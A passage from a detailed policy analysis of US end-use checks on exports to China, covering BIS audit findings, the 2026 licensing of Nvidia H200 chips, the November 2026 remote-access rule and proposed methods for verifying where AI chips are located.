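BIS managers learned about the open files from the inspector general. The case system could not alert anyone to an overdue check, so a supervisor had to look up each one individually. BIS had no plans to add alerts because it intended to replace the system.

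Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, accepted the auditors' two recommendations, which were to track every verification from approval to closure and to report the results to the head of enforcement. But he objected to the finding that BIS had "not taken adequate action" to enforce export controls for China and Hong Kong. Kessler argued that checks were only one part of enforcement and said the current administration was fixing the last one's weaknesses. (The audited period began more than a year before that administration took office.)

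Kessler's objection to the wording was reasonable, because the auditors did not examine BIS's licensing decisions or prosecutions and so could not judge enforcement as a whole. But it does not answer the narrower criticism that BIS had lost track of some of its checks. The inspector general replied that these checks are BIS's main way to verify that buyers have not diverted goods.

### Approved checks during the halt

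BIS approved 146 verifications in fiscal years 2021 and 2022, although its officials told Congress that China had allowed no checks for more than two years before October 2022. Both accounts can be true, because the auditors counted checks BIS had approved, while the officials were describing visits China had allowed. If BIS approved a check in September 2021 and an officer made the visit in November 2022, the auditors would count it under fiscal year 2021, while the officials would count it among the visits made after checks resumed.

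There were evidently many such delays. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) credited the October 2022 policy with eliminating "a backlog of end-use checks in China" in its *FY 2023 Annual Report*. BIS could also have closed some files without a visit by rating the checks unverified.

Hong Kong probably accounts for many of the rest. The auditors did not separate it from the mainland, and a BIS officer based in Hong Kong could have kept making visits while the mainland was closed. If all 146 approvals had been for the mainland and the halt had stopped those checks, the auditors should have found far more than 23 that were never conducted.

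The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg seems to contradict the halt, writing that nearly three-quarters of the checks in fiscal year 2021 took place in China and six other places. It probably mistook where the officers were stationed for where they made their visits. The seven places match the cities that BIS named as its officers' postings in its next two annual reports.

The published figures do not show how many visits officers made on the mainland in any of the five years. For fiscal year 2023, the inspector general counted 238 approvals, while Axelrod reported more than 130 completed checks over roughly the same period. Subtracting the second figure from the first does not give the number of checks in Hong Kong, because some of the 130 came from the backlog and the audit counts them under earlier years. The 130 may also include pre-license checks, which the auditors left out.

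Some of the 238 checks may not have been about Chinese users. BIS also checks Hong Kong companies that may be passing goods to Russia, and its Russia-related checks worldwide rose from 174 in fiscal year 2022 to 502 in 2023.

BIS's records might not be good enough to produce a dated list of mainland visits, which would show whether the halt there was complete. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Lack of Defined Processes and Procedures Impede Efforts to Monitor End-Use Check* (2020) reports that 1,440 of 3,106 checks had the same opening and closing date in the case system. If later entries are similar, they can't be used to determine how long MOFCOM took to arrange a visit.

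### How specialists choose shipments

The June 2026 auditors did not examine how BIS chooses which shipments to check, because their office, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, had done so a month earlier in *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026). That audit covered checks for diversion to Russia and Belarus, but it probably describes the selection of shipments to China fairly well too, since BIS uses the same systems for both.

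Eight specialists selected the Russia-related checks by searching millions of shipping records, largely by hand and with spreadsheets. A senior official compared this to "finding a needle in a haystack". Most of the specialists did not know about BIS's annual targeting strategy or did not use it. One searched transactions from the past 12 months, and another went back as far as five years. None of them made a risk assessment, and they did not keep records of the analysis behind their choices.

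The auditors also found that the case system lacked shipping papers or evidence from the visit for 111 of the 157 completed checks they reviewed. Specialists later supplied documents for 79 of these, but could not find even the officer's trip report for seven. Supervisors therefore sometimes approved a final rating without seeing the photographs or invoices that might have contradicted it.

BIS did not always act promptly on a bad result. It added one party to the watch list nearly two years after closing the check on that party. In another case, an officer found that a company had no premises in Hong Kong, where the buyer was supposed to be, and recommended it for the Unverified List. The specialist never nominated it, and supervisors blamed staff turnover.

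The inspector general had already reported these problems in the 2020 audit, which found that specialists used different search methods and that some checks stayed open for years. BIS agreed to write standard procedures, but the guides it produced explained how to enter data, not how to choose a shipment to check.

### The odds of reaching a diverted shipment

The value of 174 checks depends on the group of shipments they are drawn from. If a group of *N* shipments includes *d* diverted ones and officers check *n* at random, the chance that they reach at least one diverted shipment is approximately

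1 − (1 − *d*/*N*)ⁿ

The table assumes 100 diverted shipments in each group and random selection. In the last row, each license stands for one shipment.

| Group | Size | Checks | Chance of reaching at least one diverted shipment | Chance that a given diverted shipment is reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All exports to China and Hong Kong, fiscal year 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Exports under a license or license exception (rough estimate) | 23,000 | 174 | 53% | 0.8% |
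| Active licenses for China, 2016 to 2021 | 4,000 | 55 | 75% | 1.4% |

The estimate of 23,000 comes from figures in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary, which show that goods under a license or license exception made up about 1.3 percent of all US exports by value in fiscal year 2021. The estimate assumes that the same share applies to the number of shipments to China and Hong Kong.

The chance of checking at least one diverted shipment rises from 1 to 75 percent, even though the number of checks falls by two-thirds, because 100 diverted shipments are 2.5 percent of 4,000 but less than 0.006 percent of 1.8 million. The chance depends on how common diversion is in the group, not on the group's size. If buyers had diverted 2.5 percent of all 1.8 million exports, 174 random checks would have had a 99 percent chance of reaching at least one diverted export.

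BIS made a similar objection to the inspector general's use of total exports in the May audit. It said that farm products, for example, do not need a security check, which is a good reason to use a smaller group of exports. BIS also said that the vast majority of US exports fall outside its jurisdiction. That is doubtful because, as GAO explains, basic commercial goods can be under BIS's jurisdiction without needing a license.

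But a group made up only of licenses is too narrow, because one license can cover several shipments and a smuggler who wants to avoid attention will not apply for one.

The last column matters more to a buyer considering diversion. Even when officers have a 75 percent chance of reaching at least one of the 100 diverted shipments, they will reach only one or two on average. A 1.4 percent risk is unlikely to deter a buyer who expects a large profit.

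Good targeting can greatly improve these odds. Suppose specialists can identify 2,000 suspicious shipments that include 50 of the 100 diverted ones. If officers checked 174 of those 2,000, they would find about four diverted shipments on average. They would need about 1,000 random checks among all 23,000 shipments to do as well.

To show that its targeting works, BIS points out that almost 20 percent of its Russia-related checks were not favorable. But most of those were unverified, and officers found signs of a violation in only 38 of the 676 checks, or about 6 percent. That could still be far better than random selection would produce, but it's impossible to know without a random sample for comparison.

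Checking every item avoids the problem of sampling. Congress required this for high-performance computers in 1997, and the Bureau of Industry and Security still reports on it each year. The bureau reported no such checks for fiscal year 2023 because it had issued no licenses for the computers the requirement covers.

### Why reaching a shipment may not reveal diversion

An officer who asks to check a diverted shipment still needs the host government and the buyer to let them in. Whether the officer then recognizes that something is wrong depends partly on the officer and partly on how much notice the buyer had.

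Suppose again that buyers have diverted 2.5 percent of the shipments from which BIS chooses at random:

| Requests for checks | Chance of access to a diverted shipment | Chance that the officer recognizes diversion | Chance of discovering at least one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 55 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 55 | 20% | 50% | 13% |
| 110 | 20% | 50% | 24% |
| Any number | 0% | 50% | 0% |

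The access and recognition rates are illustrative. In the third row, doubling the number of requests raises the chance of a discovery from 13 to 24 percent, while full access would raise it to 50 percent. If the host government can identify the diverted shipments and refuses every visit to them, more requests do not help.

### What China prevented and what BIS failed to do

China's control over visits kept BIS from inspecting without notice, and it explains at least part of why checks on the mainland stopped for so long. More staff in Washington would not have solved either problem.

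Chinese procedures may also have slowed the checks that did take place. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reported that officers posted abroad made about 79 percent of its 1,509 checks in fiscal year 2023. BIS told the inspector general that it had 11 such officers in the period covered by the May audit, so each made about 108 checks a year on average. The two officers in Beijing made about 65 each if they handled all of the roughly 130 checks BIS reported for China. The need for consent from China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) could explain the gap, but so could long travel distances or more complicated sites.

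BIS's own limits explain the unrated results, the missing watch-list entries, the inconsistent selection of shipments and much of the low coverage. If each officer made 108 checks a year, BIS would need 37 officers to make one visit for each of 4,000 active licenses, more than three times as many as it had worldwide. China's consent would not have made up for that shortage, but hiring more officers would not have been enough either if the 2004 agreement does limit the United States to one full-time officer in China.

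BIS's enforcement positions increased from 171 in fiscal year 2013 to 247 in 2024, according to GAO, and its total funding rose by about half after adjusting for inflation. But between 2013 and 2023, the number of license applications it processed also rose by 53 percent, and yearly additions to the Entity List rose by 151 percent. More than half of the positions that BIS gained went to a new office that protects American communications and technology supply chains, a separate task from export controls.

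BIS also had no long-term plan for how many people it needed. It prepared a five-year strategy in 2016, but GAO found no mention of it in budget requests after fiscal year 2017. BIS officials said that unpredictable budgets discouraged them from planning more than a year ahead.

In the May audit, the inspector general recommended that BIS work out how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS refused, arguing that officers would rush to meet an arbitrary number. This is a reasonable objection to a quota, but BIS could estimate how many checks it needs without imposing one. It also already sets yearly targets for checks in its performance plan. Congress has since provided money for more export control officers.

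BIS also had to divide its officers between China and other priorities. Kurland (2024) told the Senate that the overwhelming majority of checks in 2023 were aimed at Russian and Iranian evasion through third countries or at exports to China. BIS tagged 502 of its checks in fiscal year 2023 as mainly related to Russia or Belarus, about twice the number it approved for China and Hong Kong, although some checks may be counted in both groups.

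Responsibility is hardest to assign for the 23 checks that nobody conducted. The inspector general blamed poor oversight at BIS and did not mention any refusal by MOFCOM. The auditors also recommended that supervisors make sure specialists tell officers about approved checks, which suggests that some requests never reached an officer, let alone the ministry.

This matters for the October 2022 policy because its first 60-day period starts only when BIS requests a check. The period never starts if BIS doesn't send the request, and if BIS sends it but loses track of it, MOFCOM can ignore the deadline without consequence.

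## 2025 and 2026: AI chips licensed for China and pressure on other host states

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, and similar products. Until then, BIS's default had been to refuse licenses for such sales. The government would take a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra. BIS was therefore about to license some of the most sensitive goods it controls for export to China, where its officers need permission for every visit.

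### What the January 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried out the decision on January 15, 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below two limits, one on memory bandwidth and one on total processing performance (TPP). TPP is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The TPP limit is 21,000. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800 and AMD's MI325X about 20,900, so BIS apparently set the limit just high enough to include both chips.

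Only exports from the United States qualify. BIS still presumes it will deny a license to send the same chip to China from a third country. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States first, and the government collects its 25 percent as an import duty, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

An exporter that wants case-by-case review has to provide nine certifications. Three of them concern the product and American supply. For example, the total processing performance of the chips sent to China may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers for the same product. The others cover the buyer, its customers and a laboratory test:

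| Question | Who has to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the chip perform as the exporter described? | An independent American laboratory, which tests a sample from each batch in the United States before export |
| Is the end user military, or is any party on the Entity List? | The exporter |
| How will the buyer keep prohibited users from reaching the chips remotely? | The buyer, in a description that the exporter passes to BIS |
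| Which Chinese companies will rent the chips remotely? | The exporter, using information from the buyer |
| How secure is the site? | The exporter |
| Are the chips still there after delivery? | Nobody in particular |

The rule does not mention post-shipment verification, but it commits BIS to "routinely confirm the accuracy" of relevant certifications by any method it considers appropriate. That could include visiting a licensed chip in China, though the rule does not require a visit, and any visit would still depend on MOFCOM. BIS could make accepting visits a condition of an individual license, but that condition would bind the exporter and perhaps the buyer, not MOFCOM.

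This puts much of the work of checking the buyer on a company that profits from the sale. The computer rules of 1996 were looser, because they let the exporter alone decide whether a buyer was civilian. BIS and other agencies now review every application, but much of the information they review comes from the buyer through the seller. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that the agency had also put buyers through a national security screening and had refused some orders, according to FDD (2026), a Washington research institute that favors tighter controls. Kessler did not say what the screening involved.

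Some of the conditions would be hard to check even with full access to the site. A buyer that rents out computing power must not give prohibited parties remote access to the chips or transfer model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) to users it has not disclosed. An officer in the server hall can't see either happen. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls it "structurally very difficult" to verify end use inside China, because buyers can redirect chips after import, shell companies can hide the real user, and civilian and military work are hard to separate. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the research institute IAPS, argues that the United States cannot feasibly control who uses the chips or for what.

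IAPS's claim is probably right about remote use but too strong about location. AI chips are kept in large numbers at a few sites, and officers who get in can at least count them.

### The records of 879,868 approved chips

On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing records that BIS normally keeps confidential. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS had approved 879,868 chips, spread over 21 applications between December 2025 and May 2026, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026).

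BIS approved sales of 150,000 chips each to Tencent and ByteDance, half from Nvidia and half from AMD. It approved 75,000 each for Alibaba, the ride-hailing company DiDi and the video company Kuaishou, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These figures, from EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), add up to 572,000, about two-thirds of the more than 879,000 chips approved. BIS approved far fewer chips than some applicants requested. For example, Nvidia asked to sell Tencent 445,000 H200s and received approval for 75,000.

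Even so, BIS may have approved nearly as many chips as its rule allowed. IAPS had estimated that the 50 percent cap would permit about 890,000 chips, within about 1 percent of the number approved. The estimate depends on an assumption about American sales, so the close match could be a coincidence.

BIS's tables show how many chips it was willing to let China have, but give almost no indication of how many China has. The tables are dated May 11, 2026, and their entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". This is consistent with a May 14 Reuters report, relayed in The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*, that no chips had arrived. According to Legis1, Kessler's testimony on July 14 was the first official confirmation that H200s had begun shipping to China, but Kessler described "very few shipments". Nvidia said in November that it had since stopped shipping them.

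The committee emphasized that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters story, also reported this. Being on that list does not by itself put a company under the rule's ban on military users, because the rule uses the EAR's own definition of a military end user and does not refer to the Pentagon's list. Some of the approved buyers were also added to the list only after BIS had cleared their licenses, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), which cites Bloomberg Law.

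The small number of applications makes visits more practical than they were for ordinary goods. In the year after October 2022, American officers completed about 11 checks a month in China. At that pace they could visit one site for each of the 21 approved applications in two months, if MOFCOM agreed.

An officer could check a random sample of servers instead of counting them all. A buyer with 75,000 H200s would have about 9,400 servers, at the usual eight chips each. If 5 percent of the servers are missing and the officer picks 60 serial numbers at random from the delivery records, the chance that at least one of the 60 is missing is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. If only 1 percent are missing, the chance falls to 45 percent. The officer has to choose the numbers on the spot and see those machines the same day, because a buyer who learned the numbers a week in advance could have those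 servers in place for the visit.

### The empty office in Beijing

The best-known criticism of the licenses is that BIS approved a company whose office was empty. Swanson, Huang and Bradsher (2026) made this criticism in a New York Times investigation published on November 7. Other outlets soon carried the investigation, including The Business Times, which reprinted it as *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026).

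The company, New Matrix, had been founded 17 months earlier. Its listed address was an unfinished building in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing. The building's directory did not include the company, and a receptionist and a manager at the property agency had no record of it. Corporate records tied its owners to a Chinese private equity fund that the United States had put on a trade blacklist in 2024. Two analysts who studied the records believed that New Matrix might be a front for companies associated with the fund.

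Later accounts made the finding sound more definite. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, wrote that the Commerce Department had approved chip sales to New Matrix. The Times had reported that BIS approved New Matrix to assemble H200s into computers, which makes it a middleman and not necessarily the final user. An assembler still matters a great deal for diversion because it handles every chip.

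The House records show that New Matrix appeared on several of Nvidia's applications, but they add little to the suspicion about the company. Although the committee called some of the companies on the applications "possible chip-smuggling fronts", its summary relied on public reports for its concerns about New Matrix and two others, Maginfra and Aivres Systems. The Times investigation was probably one of those reports, so the committee and the newspaper are not two independent sources.

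The evidence that the office was empty is good, since the reporters went there and asked two people who should have known the tenant. But it does not prove that the company is fake. New Matrix could work from another address, and the reporters visited months after the approval. They also did not show that New Matrix had received or diverted any chips.

But a pre-license check is meant to settle this kind of doubt, and BIS has not said whether an officer tried to visit New Matrix before the approval. Officers may have had little time to do so. Three people told The Information that Kessler pressed staff to speed up the H200 approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). BIS's table of approvals came less than four months after the rule, and a visit in China can take more than three months to arrange.

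### Why the chips did not arrive

China's government did more than BIS to keep deliveries low. Its objections had started with the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with earlier US limits. On July 31, 2025, shortly after the US government agreed to let H20 sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip.

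The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions. It also said that American experts, whom it did not name, had described Nvidia's location-tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It offered no technical evidence that the H20 had either function. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoor that would let someone access or control them remotely.

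The regulator may have feared a hidden switch or wanted an excuse to steer buyers to Chinese chips, and the summons is consistent with both motives. The summons showed that Beijing could object to verification by the chip itself as well as by a visiting officer. A Chinese company that bought a chip with a location function could now expect questions from its own regulator.

Beijing was also unenthusiastic about the H200. In January, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reported that Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, had said China was "rejecting" the chip. In May, The Next Web reported that Beijing had told its technology companies to wait, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had joined Trump's trip to Beijing to try to break the deadlock. In November, Mills, citing the Times, wrote that China was still withholding approval for large-scale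 imports and that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong.

That last figure is hard to reconcile with the "very few shipments" of July. Hong Kong counts as part of China under US export controls, so chips stored there would already have needed a license. They may have arrived between July and November, or Nvidia may have owned chips there that it had not yet delivered to Chinese customers. Mills's article is a second-hand account, and the figure needs better support.

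If the chips are in a Hong Kong warehouse, the reported 180-day limit on requests for checks could expire before anyone installs them on the mainland, assuming the limit applies and runs from the date the chips leave the United States. But Hong Kong has restricted visits less than the mainland has, so BIS may find the chips easier to inspect there than after they cross the border.

China's reluctance to buy also weakens the threat that helped BIS in 2022, because a government that is itself holding back H200 imports has much less to fear from losing them. Chinese companies may feel differently, judging by the applications for 3.4 million chips, but the government decides whether an officer may visit.

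### Whether the 2022 policy still applies

The EAR still allows BIS to list a company because its government refuses end-use checks. It is less clear whether BIS still follows the two 60-day deadlines in Axelrod's memorandum. BIS has not publicly withdrawn the memorandum, but it has given no recent sign of applying it to China.

The last known changes to the Chinese entries on the Unverified List were made in April 2025, when BIS added five parties and removed Small Leopard Electronics. Seven parties added in October 2022 were still on the list that month, which suggests that BIS may not have been following the memorandum strictly even then.

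The lack of additions to the Unverified List could mean that MOFCOM is arranging visits on time, leaving BIS with nobody to add. It could equally mean that BIS has stopped requesting checks or stopped punishing refusals. BIS has published no count of checks requested and refused in China that would settle the question. The wider slowdown at BIS makes the first explanation harder to accept on its own. According to Legis1, members of both parties complained to Kessler at the July 2026 hearing about a stalled Entity List, and he called BIS's enforcement unit overburdened.

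Trade diplomacy may also explain the restraint. In their October 2025 truce, Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, traded concessions on export controls. The United States suspended its rule extending Entity List restrictions to companies that listed parties own, and China suspended new controls on rare earths. Some members of Congress had already objected when Trump negotiated with China over export controls on earlier chips, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *U.S. Export Controls and China*. The White House summary of the October deal does not mention end-use checks, and there is no public sign that later talks dealt with them.

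In 2025 the United States offered China much better chips and took a share of the revenue, but apparently did not ask for a longer request window or shorter notice for end-use checks. If the subject really never came up, this was a missed opportunity. American negotiators may have judged that Beijing would refuse, especially when it was unsure whether it wanted the chips at all.

### The rule of November 2026

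BIS became stricter with the countries through which chips might reach Chinese companies. In May 2025 it had stopped enforcing a Biden-era rule that would have required licenses for AI chips worldwide. Some sellers apparently concluded that they could supply the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies without a license. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance stating that these sales required a license.

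FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) described the guidance as an admission that American companies might have sold an untold number of chips this way for over a year. Lawyers quoted in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) saw it as a clarification of existing law. Both can be right, because sellers can ignore or misunderstand a requirement that already exists. MOFCOM accused the United States of abusing export controls. BIS let companies keep using chips they had already bought, so the guidance did little about past sales.

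The interim final rule that followed took effect on November 19, 2026, and is open for public comment until January 19, 2027. It contains the license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

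Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. This exemption does not require BIS to trust these buyers more than others, because BIS can demand records from the parent company in the United States without going through a foreign ministry.

BIS can now refuse a license to any other buyer in the five countries if an officer can't confirm that the company is genuine. But giving inspectors access may not be enough. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case of March 2026 allege that inspectors were deceived about equipment.

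The rule also covers remote use anywhere in the world. A seller needs a license if it knows that a data center will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power (about 760 H200s) to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold applies to the combined computing power of linked data centers. Systems that only recommend products or posts are exempt.

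This threshold is low compared with the licenses for China, where BIS approved batches of 75,000 H200s, which have about 100 times as much computing power. The comparison is imperfect because a data center abroad may hold newer chips that BIS would not license for China. But a Chinese company could receive permission to own many H200s at home, yet trigger a license requirement by renting a small fraction of that number in Malaysia.

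Data centers that exceeded the threshold before the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS can threaten to restrict only future shipments, as is the case after a failed post-shipment verification.

### Pressing a state instead of a company

The Bureau of Industry and Security also warned governments that it will monitor for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. For those countries, it will consider import restrictions, new license requirements for chips, or a lower status in the export control system. It may also put individual companies on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them.

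| | October 2022 policy | November 2026 warning |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the penalty | The company that BIS could not check | The country's exporters and chip buyers, or particular companies |
| What triggers it | The government prevents an end-use check | The government tolerates evasion |
| Deadline | 60 days, then 60 more | None |
| Main penalty | Loss of American goods | Loss of chips, status or sales to the United States |

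The 2026 threat of import restrictions is potentially much larger. Under the 2022 policy, a government that refused a check put one company's American supplies at risk. Import restrictions could hurt factories that have never bought an AI chip, and a government willing to sacrifice one data center might be unwilling to sacrifice its clothing or electronics exports.

The threat to restrict imports from Malaysia or Brazil may be less credible than the smaller penalty threatened in the 2022 policy. Import restrictions would raise costs for American companies and could damage relations well beyond chips, and BIS has committed only to considering them. A government that doubts Washington will act has little reason to change, however severe the penalty. The 2022 policy set a deadline, and BIS promptly carried out the threat against Russian companies.

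The trigger is also harder to prove. BIS knows when a request for a check has gone unanswered, but to show that a government tolerates evasion, BIS must establish that evasion happened and that officials knew or should have known. Some governments may lack the staff to inspect data centers or investigate shell companies, and a threat would not provide that staff. The warning does not list refusal of end-use checks as a form of tolerance, though BIS could presumably treat refusal as evidence of it.

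Both approaches burden parties that have done nothing wrong. In 2022 these were Chinese companies whose ministry would not schedule a visit. Now an honest data center operator in Thailand needs a license because of what other buyers in the region may have done, and it could face further restrictions if its government does not satisfy Washington. Unlike the Chinese companies in 2022, it can try to clear its name before the chips ship.

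The warning puts much less pressure on China. BIS already places China among the countries it restricts most, so a lower status would change little, and new import restrictions would endanger the truce. The United States has therefore aimed its strongest threat at countries that are mostly intermediaries between the seller and China, while MOFCOM can still decline visits to check the chips licensed for China itself.

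## What the record implies for checking where AI chips are

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) would have less control over verification if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could check a chip without sending anyone. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe ten ways to verify compliance with the export rules for AI chips, and they think each could be in use within about a year. They rate how effective each method is and how much it intrudes on the chips' owner. Given the experience in China, it also matters who else can stop a method from working.

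### Whose permission each method needs

Most of these methods work only if the chips' owner, the host state or both allow them.

| Method | What the owner has to do | How the host state can stop it | Effectiveness, according to Avellar and Grunewald |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Open the site and show the chips | Refuse or delay the visit | High |
| Remote video | Install cameras, or carry one through the site | Forbid the owner to send the footage | Medium |
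| Return of randomly chosen chips | Remove the chips and ship them within a day or two | Forbid or hold up the shipment | High |
| Delay-based location verification | Keep the chips running, connected and able to reply | Forbid or block the replies | High |
| Checks on the buyer before export | Supply ordinary business information | Close company records to foreigners | Medium |

Avellar and Grunewald want on-site inspectors to test that machines run and to check the identity of the staff who show them around. Both precautions respond to the Super Micro case, in which prosecutors allege that the smugglers put serial-number stickers on dummy servers and that one of them posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. The paper also suggests that BIS could accredit private auditors to make visits. This would ease the shortage of officers but probably not the problem of consent, because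 an auditor reporting to BIS would still be doing American enforcement work in China.

Remote video lets an auditor inspect a data center without anyone crossing a border. The owner installs fixed cameras, or an employee carries a camera through the building while the auditor gives unexpected instructions, which make it harder to fake the feed with AI. But a Chinese company might need official approval under China's Data Security Law to send pictures of its server halls to a foreign enforcement agency. Live footage might fall outside that law, but few companies would want to risk breaking it.

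The return method works more like a spot check. BIS picks serial numbers at random, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, which leaves little time to bring a chip back from another country. The burden on the owner looks modest. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 AI chips at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year because of faults. At that rate, a buyer with 75,000 H200s would already remove about 340 a year. If BIS asked for 60 chips every quarter, the buyer would have to remove another 240 a year.

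However, a chip's return shows only that it was nearby. If a Chinese company had lent the chip to a military institute across town, it could still arrive on time. The paper suggests starting with places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, where the main worry is that chips will leave the country.

Checks on buyers need the least cooperation abroad. Before a sale, the exporter searches company filings and other public records for links to restricted parties. Such records linked the owners of New Matrix, the company with the empty office in Beijing, to a blacklisted fund. The exporter has a financial interest in finding nothing, but BIS can require an American exporter to let an independent auditor review its work. However, a buyer that passes every check can still resell the chips a month later.

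### Timing a signed reply

Delay-based location verification is the most promising substitute for a visit. It estimates where a chip is from the time the chip takes to answer a signed request from a server at a known place, called a landmark. It works like this:

1. The landmark sends the chip a new random number and records the time.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds, and sends it back.
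3. The landmark records when the reply arrives and checks the signature. Nobody could have prepared the reply in advance, because the number is new, and no other device should be able to produce the signature.
4. The landmark works out the farthest away the chip could be.

A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the signal had at most *t*/2 milliseconds to travel each way, so the distance *d* to the chip is limited:

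*d* ≤ 200 × *t*/2 = 100*t* km

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark. The chip is usually much closer than that, because cables take indirect routes and the equipment needs time to respond. If the reply is slow, the test can't confirm that the chip is near the landmark, even if it is.

How useful the limit is depends on the landmark's distance from China. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province to Singapore, is almost 2,000 km away, so a reply to a Singapore landmark within 15 milliseconds rules out a data center in Hainan or mainland China. The Chinese border is only about 800 km from Bangkok, so a chip that replied to a landmark there within 10 milliseconds could still be in southern China.

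The method is much less informative for chips that BIS has licensed for China. BIS already expects those chips to be in China and wants to know whether the approved buyer still has them. Moving a chip 10 km across a city changes the minimum round trip by 0.1 milliseconds, which ordinary network variation can easily hide. Landmarks outside the country are also too far away to locate a chip precisely. Seoul is about 950 km from Beijing, and a circle of that radius around Seoul also includes Shanghai. Landmarks inside China would give tighter limits, but they would be subject to Chinese law and vulnerable to interference by China.

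The cost is small for a company like Nvidia. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware (the chip's built-in software) would cost under $1 million, and running the landmarks would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. A rudimentary prototype already works on Nvidia's H100, which is from the same generation as the H200. Nvidia is developing its own version and reportedly plans to introduce it on its newer Blackwell chips.

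The method can be evaded. An owner may be able to distort the timing, or an attacker could take over a landmark. More landmarks and a register of where each chip should be would make evasion harder.

### When a chip does not answer

If the owner cooperates, this could replace much of what an officer does on a visit. BIS could have thousands of chips checked every day for as long as they remained in use, without an appointment or months of notice. Its officers made just over 130 visits in China in the year after October 2022.

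The chips still have to be on and connected, and the owner has to let them respond. A chip in a crate or a warehouse can't respond, so the method would miss diversion between the factory and the data center. The host state can also interfere. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method "not invasive", which is fair for the data center, but Beijing has already objected to the idea of tracking functions in Nvidia's chips. It could forbid companies to let their chips respond, or block the traffic at the border.

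If a chip stops responding, BIS faces much the same uncertainty as when MOFCOM leaves a request unanswered, because the chip may be broken, switched off for maintenance or smuggled. The pattern across a buyer's chips can still help. If 74,000 of 75,000 respond, BIS can ask about the other 1,000 by serial number. If all 75,000 stop responding on the same day, the likely cause is a network fault or a decision by the owner or the government.

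Avellar and Grunewald would use delay measurements for continuous monitoring, and video or a visit when something looks wrong. In Malaysia, an officer might be able to follow up within days. In China, the visit would need MOFCOM's permission, the same constraint BIS already faces with end-use checks. To avoid this, BIS would have to act on missing responses without waiting for a visit, for example by holding back the buyer's next shipment if too many chips fail to respond for 30 days.

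### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some kind of location check. Representative Bill Huizenga and seven colleagues from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on May 15, 2025, according to the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025). A House committee approved it on March 26, 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

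In June, Huizenga offered a revised version for the annual defense bill, published as the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It would give the Commerce Department 210 days after enactment to recommend security mechanisms to Congress and 270 days to propose regulations. Within a year, every covered chip a company exports would need a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the secretary of commerce names.

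The secretary could choose among four kinds of mechanism, and vary the choice by region and by company:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, where an American company keeps continuous control of them
- location checks that use landmarks, as described above
- anything else that can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

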